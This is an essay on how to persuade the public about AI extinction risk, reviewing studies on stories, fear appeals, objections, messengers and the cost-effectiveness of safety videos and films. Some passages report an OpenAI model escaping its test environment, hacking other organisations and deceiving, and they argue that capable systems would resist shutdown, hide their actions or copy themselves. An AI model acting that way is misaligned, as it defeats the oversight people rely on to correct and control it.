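Writing about themselves made both issues feel much closer to people, but it clearly changed their policy views only on satellites. The ready-made stories are the closest thing in the study to ordinary fiction, and we can compare them with irrelevant writing by subtracting one row of the table from another. The stories made the issues feel closer, by 0.44 and 0.52, but did little to increase support for the policies. Readers' attitudes were 0.06 lower on science funding and only 0.13 higher on satellites.

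Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions on science funding were already more settled, because the news had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite security. People who knew little about science funding changed their attitudes, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs. AI now gets a lot of coverage, so a story may not easily change opinions about AI in general. It may more easily change opinions about what the law should say on superintelligence, which far fewer people have thought about.

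One detail, the 14-month wait, was the second most common reason participants gave both for the exercise working and for it failing. It helped some people picture the cuts but gave others a specific claim to reject. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". So besides the conjunction fallacy, scenario writers have to worry that a precise date or number can lose readers who would have accepted a vaguer account.

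Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. Others said the satellite story never explained how better security would have prevented the attack. A film about AI could easily have the same flaw if it follows a family through a disaster and leaves out the decisions that caused it.

The researchers measured everything right after the exercise, so the effects may have faded within days. They also tested the exercise as a whole, so they can't say how much of the result came from the personal details. Campaigners on AI risk would also have reason to hesitate before copying it, because the system could make an invented danger feel as close as a real one, and a group that warned about powerful AI while using AI to work on people's feelings would be easy to attack.

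### Labels, realism and what comes after the story

Experiments on other subjects suggest that labelling a story as fiction would do little to prevent this. Green and Brock found that telling readers whether a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to its effect. But those labels didn't include how likely the events were. If authors added a note that they give their ending one chance in ten, readers would at least have a number to weigh against the confidence they built up while reading.

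The evidence on realism is weaker. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, people who found their own story realistic also felt closer to the issue and supported the policy more, but they may have found it realistic because they already agreed. People complained about plausibility more often in the satellite experiment, where attitudes moved most, so some disbelief evidently doesn't stop a story from changing attitudes. To learn more, researchers would have to compare a sober and an extravagant version of the same story.

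The news and conversation around a story may matter more than either. Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months after the first survey. Watching science fiction predicted a change in support for AI only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, predicted support, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who seldom watched it. Among people who rarely followed such news, the two groups were almost level. Frequent conversation about technology was linked to lower support among regular viewers, with a score of 1.77 for those who often discussed it with friends and family and 2.65 for those who seldom did.

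Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, made the friendly machines in films seem more believable and the menacing ones less so, while people dwelt on the menacing ones in conversation. These combinations of films with news or conversation explained only about one extra percentage point of the differences in people's attitudes. The survey also can't show that anyone talked about AI because of a film, and it predates ChatGPT. But it fits the experiment with pictures, in which a menacing machine worsened opinions of AI most when a warning came with it.

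Advocates could test the sequence with *Writing Doom*, the short film about television writers and a superintelligent villain. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch the film, hear the argument from a speaker, or do both, and question them a month later. They should ask how worried people are and also what would make an AI system dangerous, because anyone who answers "consciousness" has misunderstood the risk. Until someone runs that experiment, an organiser who screens the film should also book a speaker to explain which parts of the plot the danger depends on.

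## Why audiences dismiss the argument, and what reduces dismissal

In August 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities collected reasons why some people aren't worried about AI. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses what 342 Americans wrote after rejecting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk.

### The reasons people give

The organisation recruited 1,101 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in online studies, and asked whether they agreed with the statement and why. One researcher grouped the disagreeing participants' explanations by theme, and a second checked the grouping. Some answers fitted more than one theme.

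| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

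People who disagree are a minority. In the organisation's earlier survey of the American public, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

The wording of the statement, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, probably made the top answer more common. Many people objected to the comparison, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Such a person might still want strict rules for AI. Others thought climate change was more urgent. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%), so campaigners can't assume that young people will put AI first because they have more of their lives ahead of them.

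The table doesn't include the complaints that people warn about AI for profit or that nothing can be done, but this doesn't show that such views are rare. Respondents judged a sentence rather than a speaker, and someone who doubts that governments will act on AI can still agree that they should.

Rethink Priorities also cautions that people may not know why they disagree, and may think of a reason only when someone asks for one. For example, someone who says engineers can always switch AI off may learn why they could fail, then decide that climate change is more urgent anyway.

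### Different dismissals need different answers

People who think AI could never threaten humanity are often missing a step in the argument. One respondent didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the dangerous computer, and another thought AI would have no reason to take over because it has no emotions. Both missed that a system with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

Some AI experts raise this objection too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 35% of the 111 experts agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always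 turn off such systems, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning about safety research may change experts' minds, but experts who already worry about AI are also more likely to read that research, and some of those surveyed work in the field.

People who think the danger is far off may have heard warnings before. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and noted that "here we are 39 years later". A campaigner who gives this person a new date risks adding another wrong prediction. A better answer is that preparation takes time. If governments need three years to negotiate a treaty and five more to set up inspections, they must begin eight years before the danger arrives, whether that is in 2035 or 2050. Fast AI progress may have weakened this objection since 2023, but 42% of experts in the more recent survey still thought that AI better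 than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about.

When people say that other problems matter more, an advocate doesn't have to persuade them otherwise. People can worry about several problems at once. For *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 worries about AI, and the average participant was at least somewhat concerned about 15 of them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, while handing over more and more control to AI ranked seventh, close to most of the others. People can also support a law without ranking its subject first. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants supported six measures on AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

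Respondents who mention AI's benefits don't always deny the danger. One thought AI could improve daily life but needed controls like those on nuclear weapons. An advocate can agree with this person about the benefits and go straight to discussing controls.

A listener who suspects the speaker's motives is harder to answer, because a better argument from the same speaker won't help. Someone who thinks nothing can be done may already accept the argument. Several people in the focus groups talked like this. Some liberals expected companies to ignore new rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men thought nothing would hold China back if America regulated itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. More evidence of danger could make these people feel worse without making them more willing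 to act.

### Fear, and whether anything can be done

Health researchers use the Extended Parallel Process Model to explain this kind of dismissal. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a frightening message makes people ask how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. Their answer to the second question depends on response efficacy, the belief that a measure would work, and self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry it out. People who see a serious threat try to deal with the danger if they also see an effective response. If they don't, they try to deal with their fear instead, for example by avoiding the message or telling themselves that the threat is exaggerated.

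According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach reported in 1953 that anxious audiences could stop paying attention, turn against the speaker or play down the threat. Some people who dismiss AI risk may therefore be frightened rather than unconvinced. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that thoughts of death have a similar effect and conclude that campaigners should start with another subject. The theory of fear appeals suggests that campaigners could keep the frightening subject if they also offered a response that people believed in.

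People have disagreed for decades about whether frightening messages work at all. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who think these messages make people defensive and rarely succeed, and supporters who think they improve attitudes and behaviour. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

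*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behavior, and it found that the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, tested how 1,200 Americans responded to fear and hope in messages about AI, and published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned participants to read one of three articles or none. Each article explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the risks, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

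The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. About 9% of people who read the frightening article gave existential risk from AI the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who read no article. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of that in the no-article group. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. Communicators who use fear therefore also need to appear trustworthy.

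All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, and people who thought so supported it more. Fear was also linked to higher support, so the two may work best together. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

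Johanna advises caution because this was her first such study and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A reader of her post noted that she used only one article for each emotion, so something else in the articles could explain the differences. The link between efficacy and support is also weaker evidence than the comparison between articles, because she assigned the articles but not people's belief in regulation, and people who already like regulation will tend to think it works.

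Still, the results fit the theory, and they suggest that the right tone depends on the request. A group that wants a pause can rely more on fear, while one that wants a regulator should also explain what the regulator would do. Neither can offer an action as simple as a vaccination appointment. A voter has to believe both that a law would work and that her call to a legislator could help pass it. Johanna measured the belief about regulation, but the surveys around *The Day After* found that people came to feel less able to do anything useful.

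### Raising objections and answering them

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports a series of polls in which mentioning the main objections to the argument, as an honest speaker may want to do, seems to have backfired. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven arguments, then gave a second estimate.

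At first, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people in this comparison, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 80 tries. The main poll left out the counterarguments. In that poll, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

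AI Impacts calls this poll small and scrappy, and participants answered so inconsistently that a change of 1.3 points is weak evidence. The researchers did not randomly assign people within one poll to see counterarguments or not, so other differences between the polls could explain part of the change. People moved their estimates much more when they answered with a slider, probably because they couldn't find the same number again. One of the eleven "arguments" was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising estimates.

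How AI Impacts presented the counterarguments also matters. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the argument that AI will intensify competition that harms everyone, followed by the counterargument that nobody knows which way AI would push the many competitive situations in the world. It then gives the reader no help in deciding between them. A commenter on the poll suggested adding a reply to each counterargument.

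Research on other subjects supports this suggestion. According to *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, earlier experiments found that two-sided messages, which mention the opposing view, are more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages if they also refute that view. Messages that mention it without refuting it tend to do worse than one-sided ones. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, cites a study in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people who firmly believed the false claim, partly because they appreciated having their view acknowledged. But the paper adds that the benefit depends on the context.

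Advocates shouldn't expect too much from any such technique. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to mention the other side. The choices made little difference on average, and techniques were unreliable even under the conditions in which they were supposed to work. A better reason to answer objections is that audiences will hear them anyway. Someone who first hears the off-switch objection from a sceptic, after a talk that never mentioned it, may wonder what else the speaker left out. The speaker at the Harvard event avoided this by answering objections in front of the audience.

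### Human words for machines

Advocates often say an AI system "wants" or "decides" something. Critics say such anthropomorphic language misleads the public and makes AI seem more capable than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it changes people's opinions of AI. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about chatbot technology or the systems that recommend videos and products. One version said nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

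The wording made little difference. The researchers measured 13 opinions, including how responsible people held developers for harm and whether they thought humans might lose control of AI. Among the 718 people who read these articles, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the opinions and was inconclusive on the other. Effects could still build up over years of reading such language, and these articles were explanations rather than warnings. For now, though, advocates can choose the more accurate phrase without worrying that it will lose them listeners. They have good reason to avoid "the AI wants to kill us", which invites the reply that machines have no feelings.

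Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet, several pages of published articles about catastrophic risks and serious social harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a clearly less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for safety testing was about 37, meaning that the answers were about 37 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it had not. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed beliefs about loss of control, the topic closest to existential risk.

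The result on testing is less convincing than the result on AI's effect on society, where the question was the same before and after the reading. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing each time, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers. If confidence in testing did fall, that is a problem for campaigners for compulsory safety tests, because voters won't demand tests they think are useless. Such a campaign should explain what a test can find and what happens if a model fails.

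### Who gives the warning

Most audiences care who is making an argument, and for a long time they had little except the speaker's word to go on. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 2019 argument by Neri and Cozman that awareness of existential risk may come more from what experts say than from actual incidents. Philosophers can judge an argument without caring who makes it, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) deliberately leaves out the people behind the three common objections it examines.

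Campaigners often respond to doubt by pointing out how many experts are worried. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, but participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Some participants may have trusted the experts and lowered their estimates, which would mean the argument did poorly because of the figure rather than distrust of experts. Quoting 5% may still raise concern in someone who has never considered the danger, but it could reassure someone who thought the risk was higher.

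The heads of AI companies know the technology well but also profit from it, so a sceptic can see their warnings as boasts about how powerful their products are. *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows* quotes another suspicion, that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support regulation because smaller rivals would struggle to comply.

In July 2026, Engagious tested a message telling people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. It played the message to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its closed test environment and hacking others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had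 not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Citing an incident seems to have succeeded where citing executives failed, but the test can't show how much was due to the change of messenger, because Engagious also replaced another argument in the second round and openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it didn't randomly assign them to the two versions. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an earlier essay, argued that frightening behaviour by real systems could change the public debate and that advocates should be ready to respond. Advocates would also have to explain how an incident relates to extinction, or listeners may conclude that companies only need a more secure place to test their models.

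The public doesn't have much trust in executives or in AI scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed national samples of Americans. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 in 2025, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. They rated AI scientists especially poorly on unintended consequences. Liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about AI scientists than about other scientists. The gap in their overall ratings was 0.28 points for AI scientists, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023.

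These ratings could mean that people don't believe AI scientists who say the technology is dangerous. They could also mean that people already think AI scientists are careless and find it easy to believe that they will build something they can't control. The survey measured views of the scientists and their work, not of warnings, so it can't show which is right. The small political gap is more clearly good news, since people on one political side are less likely to dismiss a scientist's warning about AI as a group. That could change if one party adopts the issue. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that speaking about disputed risks affects how people see scientists' politics and credibility.

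A speaker's personal reputation can matter more than the average rating of their profession. *Existential risk I don't get it*, a sceptical column from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares current fears with earlier ones that came to nothing. But the columnist promises to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagree, largely out of respect for some of the people who are worried. This is only one person's reaction, but it suggests that an expert audience should hear from someone whose technical work it already respects.

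Experiments on messengers are scarce. In one on AI's environmental impact, it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but neither was selling AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the public might be put off because most people who warn about AI are nerdy white men. David, a survey researcher, replied that women in his surveys supported regulation and a pause more than men did, which counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out. He also said that testing other messengers would be fairly straightforward.

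An engineer who gives up a well-paid job over safety is harder to accuse of advertising than an AI executive, but nobody seems to have tested whether resigning makes the engineer's warning more persuasive. A useful experiment would give all participants the same warning and randomly attribute it to an AI executive, a university scientist or an engineer who had resigned over safety.

### One paragraph, rewritten

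Here is the kind of paragraph that people find easy to dismiss:

> AI experts and the heads of the leading AI companies agree that AI could wipe out humanity. One day soon, a superintelligent machine will wake up, decide that it no longer needs us and take over the world. This threat is as serious as nuclear war, and by the time we notice it, it will be too late.

A version that uses the evidence could read:

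> In the summer of 2026, an AI model that OpenAI was testing escaped its closed test environment, hacked into other organisations' computers and used deception. Future systems could be far more capable, and if people lost control of one, it could kill everyone. Switching it off might not work, because a system can't finish a task once it is off, so one that plans ahead has a reason to hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere first. Nobody knows how soon this could happen, and safety rules take years to put in place. Congress could start now by making companies report incidents like the one in 2026 and let government experts test their most powerful models before release. The tests could reveal dangerous behaviour while people can still correct it. You can ask your representative to support such a law, even if other issues matter more to you.

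| Change | Finding behind it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with an incident instead of company heads | The incident persuaded Engagious' groups after company heads had failed with conservatives | Weak: focus groups, with several changes at once |
| Still says that AI could kill everyone | The frightening article raised perceived risk most in Johanna's experiment | Moderate: random assignment, but one article per emotion |
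| Raises the off switch and answers it | Two-sided messages with refutation beat one-sided ones on other subjects | Moderate, but untested on AI risk and probably a small effect |
| Proposes a law and explains how it would help | People who thought regulation would work supported it more | Weak to moderate: a correlation that fits the theory of fear appeals |
| Drops nuclear war and allows for other priorities | Many people told Rethink Priorities that they rejected the comparison | Weak: people's own explanations |
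| Replaces "soon" with the time that rules take | Many also said that AI was not a threat yet | Weak: nobody has tested this answer |
| Leaves out expert agreement | Expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll | Very weak: an informal poll with erratic answers |
| Removes "wake up" and "decide" | Human words had little immediate effect on opinions in Hou and colleagues' experiment | Fairly strong evidence that this won't persuade anyone, so the reason is accuracy |

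The new paragraph leaves out the call for a compulsory "kill switch", one of the measures Engagious recommends, because a reader who has just learned why a capable system might evade its off switch would see the contradiction. A kill switch could still be useful for weaker systems, but explaining this would take more space.

Metaphors also do little, on average, to change attitudes. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and attitude change, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation. The correlation rose to 0.42, or about 18% of the variation, for a single new metaphor placed early in a message about a familiar subject. But losing control of superintelligence is not a familiar subject, and O'Keefe and Hoeken's review is a reason to distrust findings that depend on such ideal conditions.

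The two paragraphs differ in so many ways, including length, that comparing them directly would show only which was better overall. A campaign that can afford one experiment could show half the participants the new paragraph and the other half a version that replaces the sentences about what Congress could do and how tests would help with neutral text of the same length. It could keep the final request to support a safety law in both versions and count how many people in each group contact their representative.

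## Video and film

Few people go looking for something to read about losing control of AI, but video can reach them anyway because YouTube and TikTok constantly suggest what to watch next. Someone who came for a science documentary may end up spending half an hour on a video about superintelligence. The most successful videos have cost well under a dollar per hour of viewing. Viewers can leave whenever they like, so the time they spend watching is at least a sign of interest.

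### The price of a watched minute

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which channels give donors the most for their money. They hoped to start an equivalent for AI safety of GiveWell, which publishes estimates of how much good different charities do. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

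Dividing the result by the cost in dollars gives a channel's score.

A viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person, so a video's total is its views multiplied by its length and the average share watched. If a channel's owner hadn't sent in data, Abramovitch and Chen generally assumed that people watched 33% of each video. The short film *Writing Doom*, for example, is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views, which makes about 4.6 million viewer-minutes if people watched a third of it on average. One commenter guessed that the film's $20,000 prize covered its cost. If so, each dollar bought about 228 viewer-minutes.

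The three remaining factors are matters of judgement:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, or at a turning point in their career, counts for more. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video conveys something important. The standard is an average minute by Robert Miles, the best-known maker of videos on AI safety. If a donor thinks four minutes of another video are worth one of his, that video scores 0.25.
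- Qm is the alignment of the message with the donor's own views, from −1 to 1. A donor who most wants people to change careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video about a pause 0.5.

Abramovitch and Chen count unpaid work as a cost, because otherwise a channel could look efficient just by not paying its owner. They also subtract advertising and sponsorship income from the cost. This raises the scores of channels that people want to watch, but as a channel gets close to breaking even, its net cost approaches zero and its score rises without limit.

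They found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes and channels that earned money did best. By comparison, paying people the world's average income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Promoting a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents per 15-second view, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl also bought about 8, or 24 if American viewers count three times as much as the average person.

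These comparisons make the channels look better than they should. The range of 150 to 300 includes the quality factors, with an audience score of at least 2 for every channel, while the figures of 8 and 10 are unadjusted. The list also includes only channels that found an audience, but anyone who funds new ones will pay for some that fail. On the other hand, the advertising figures leave out the cost of making an advertisement, and its viewers didn't choose to watch it. Chen is more confident in the ranking than in any claim about what one unit is worth.

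### How opinions decide the ranking

Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and TikTok clips about AI, soon disputed the ranking, saying his clips should score 389 per dollar instead of 18. He said Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his viewer-minutes by a factor of about ten and had put his costs at $24,000, when he had done four weeks of work at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that the cost should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been making clips for 13 weeks and his unpaid time counted too. With Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120.

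Robert Miles also disputed Abramovitch and Chen's estimates, which put his costs at $1 million and the time people spent watching his videos at 32 million minutes. He thought he had received only about $300,000, and his channel's records showed 46 million minutes. His popular videos for another channel, Computerphile, added an estimated 97 million minutes. By his calculation, the estimates had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up.

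Better records and an agreed way of pricing unpaid work would settle most of this, but not the quality factors. For Trazzi's YouTube channel, Abramovitch's factors multiply to 0.2 and Trazzi's to 2.7, so using Trazzi's would raise the channel's score more than thirteenfold with the same number of views. Trazzi pointed out that his second most watched video was an interview with Miles, whose own channel had a quality score 60 times as high.

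Two donors can rank the same channels in opposite orders from the same data. In a hypothetical example, one channel is popular and explains AI to a general audience, while the other is technical and reaches mostly programmers.

| | Popular channel | Technical channel |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 100 | 20 |
| Ana's quality factors (Qa × Qf × Qm) | 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 12 × 1 × 1 = 12 |
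| Ana's score | 40 | 240 |
| Ben's quality factors (Qa × Qf × Qm) | 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 | 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 |
| Ben's score | 80 | 40 |

Ana would fund the technical channel because she wants to recruit researchers, while Ben would fund the popular one because he wants voters to hear about the risk. None of their factors is unreasonable, since Abramovitch gave a factor of 12 to Miles's audience and 4 to that of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers.

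Abramovitch and Chen invite readers to copy their spreadsheet and enter their own numbers, which is the best way to use it. Donors can then see what their own opinions imply and which opinion affects the result most. Donors who disagree about the purpose of outreach can't use it to settle which channel is best.

### Counting emails and changed minds

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if donors want people to act. His favourite example is the channel Siliconversations, which released a video in May 2025 showing that viewers could email their representatives about AI in 17 seconds, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views.

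ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. According to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations, it produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been one for every 700 views. Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because the request was the whole point of the video, while most creators talk about the risk in general and leave a link underneath.

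That is probably part of the reason, but the two channels also had different audiences. People who already follow a small channel about AI may be more willing to write to a legislator than people who like animated science videos. Some of the people who sent emails may have first heard of the risk from a bigger channel. Trazzi accepts that a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years, and suggests comparing only videos that have the same purpose, such as introducing newcomers to the subject or getting people to act.

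He proposes multiplying views by successful requests per view, which gives the number of actions, and then applying the quality factors. Emails are much easier to count than fidelity is to measure. But a donor comparing an email campaign with a video about careers still has to decide how many emails are worth one new researcher, and that judgment is as subjective as anything in the original formula.

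A creator could also ask viewers whether they had changed their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that mainly places articles in newspapers and magazines, surveys people before and after they see its work. Its founder told Abramovitch and Chen that 22% had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. He said the group had tested some YouTube videos in the same way. He put the group's total at about 1.8 million people, but admitted that his audience figures were based mostly on circulation and might be too high.

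Martin Percy makes interactive videos with a survey built in. He asks people at the start and end of his workshops how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to 40%, though these people signed up for a workshop and Percy is promoting his own work. His method would be easy to copy on YouTube, where creators can see how long people watched but learn little about what they understood.

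### Two hits from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit best known for career advice, started the YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) gives an unusually open account of the channel's spending and results. One video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, tells the story of the *AI 2027* scenario. The other is about the day Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

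| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Stated cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

The last cost per hour should be nearer $0.42 if the other figures are right, and Messinger assumed that staff spent as long on the MechaHitler video as on the earlier one. Neither detail changes the results much. Before any adjustment for quality, the *AI 2027* video produced about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar and the MechaHitler video about 144. Even the MechaHitler video produced about 18 times as much viewing per dollar as Abramovitch and Chen's estimate for paid promotion. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for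 its first release.

Messinger mainly credits the choice of topic, since videos about *AI 2027* had done unusually well for other channels, including the BBC World Service. She also mentions the story, an emotional ending, and a more cinematic look than most of YouTube, which came from a producer with a film background. The host, Aric Floyd, is a former actor who knows the subject well. 80,000 Hours announced the video to 500,000 newsletter subscribers, and the team kept testing new titles and preview images after the launch.

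With only two videos, nobody can tell which of these things mattered. The MechaHitler video had the same host and similar production values. A larger share of people who saw its title clicked on it, and they watched more of it, yet it had less than a third of the views. The popular YouTuber Hank Green told his followers to watch it twice, with no noticeable effect on views. Messinger suspects people shared it less and its ending was weaker. A simpler explanation is that the first video did well partly by luck. In September, before the MechaHitler video came out, she had said people should expect the next one to do worse.

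Over 97% of the people who rated the *AI 2027* video liked it, but some commenters on that video and the MechaHitler video complained of fear-mongering. Others found the *AI 2027* video too speculative, disliked its focus on rivalry between America and China, or thought it gave too much credence to the idea that systems like ChatGPT could lead to superintelligence. Some viewers of the MechaHitler video thought it was too hard on Musk, while others thought it was too soft on him.

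Matt Reardon made a more serious criticism, that the *AI 2027* video didn't make an argument. A viewer could follow the whole story without learning why an AI system would turn against people, and so couldn't explain it to a friend who asked. Research on stories suggests that absorbed audiences object less, so the video may also have convinced people who couldn't defend what they now believed. Reardon thought the MechaHitler video did better, perhaps because it dealt with something that had happened. The team seems to have had a similar concern. After the videos passed 10 million and 3 million views, it decided that it hadn't been stating its central message directly, and made another video that goes through the whole argument.

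Messinger and Floyd announced the channel in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, promising videos about the risks and "what people can do about them". In December, Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something but wasn't sure what. It had no good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behaviour, so it was also unsure how much an hour of viewing was worth compared with an hour of reading. The *AI 2027* video ends with suggestions and links, so the team could start by counting the viewers who follow them.

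### *The AI Doc* in cinemas

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, had won an Oscar for a film about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to Sundance Institute's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, he refused the producers at first, and they told him the subject was too important to turn down. He was about to become a father, and he built the film around the question of what kind of world his son would live in.

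The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, describes how Roher's film unfolds. People who fear extinction explain the danger in plain terms. Roher panics and openly asks for reasons to be hopeful, and AI enthusiasts gladly offer them. Critics of AI's present harms then talk about faked videos and inequality, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answer friendly questions. The film ends by urging viewers to call Congress and push for an international agreement.

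Both a prominent campaigner for faster AI development and a member of MIRI's staff recommended the film. Mowshowitz thinks it gave each side what that side most wanted, which he considers more effective than a diatribe. He says the enthusiasts offered little beyond the point that technology has helped people before, and that a careful viewer will notice this. But a less careful viewer may remember only that some experts are worried and others aren't. The worried experts do at least respond that the benefits of AI don't remove the danger, which is the kind of reply that two-sided messages seem to need.

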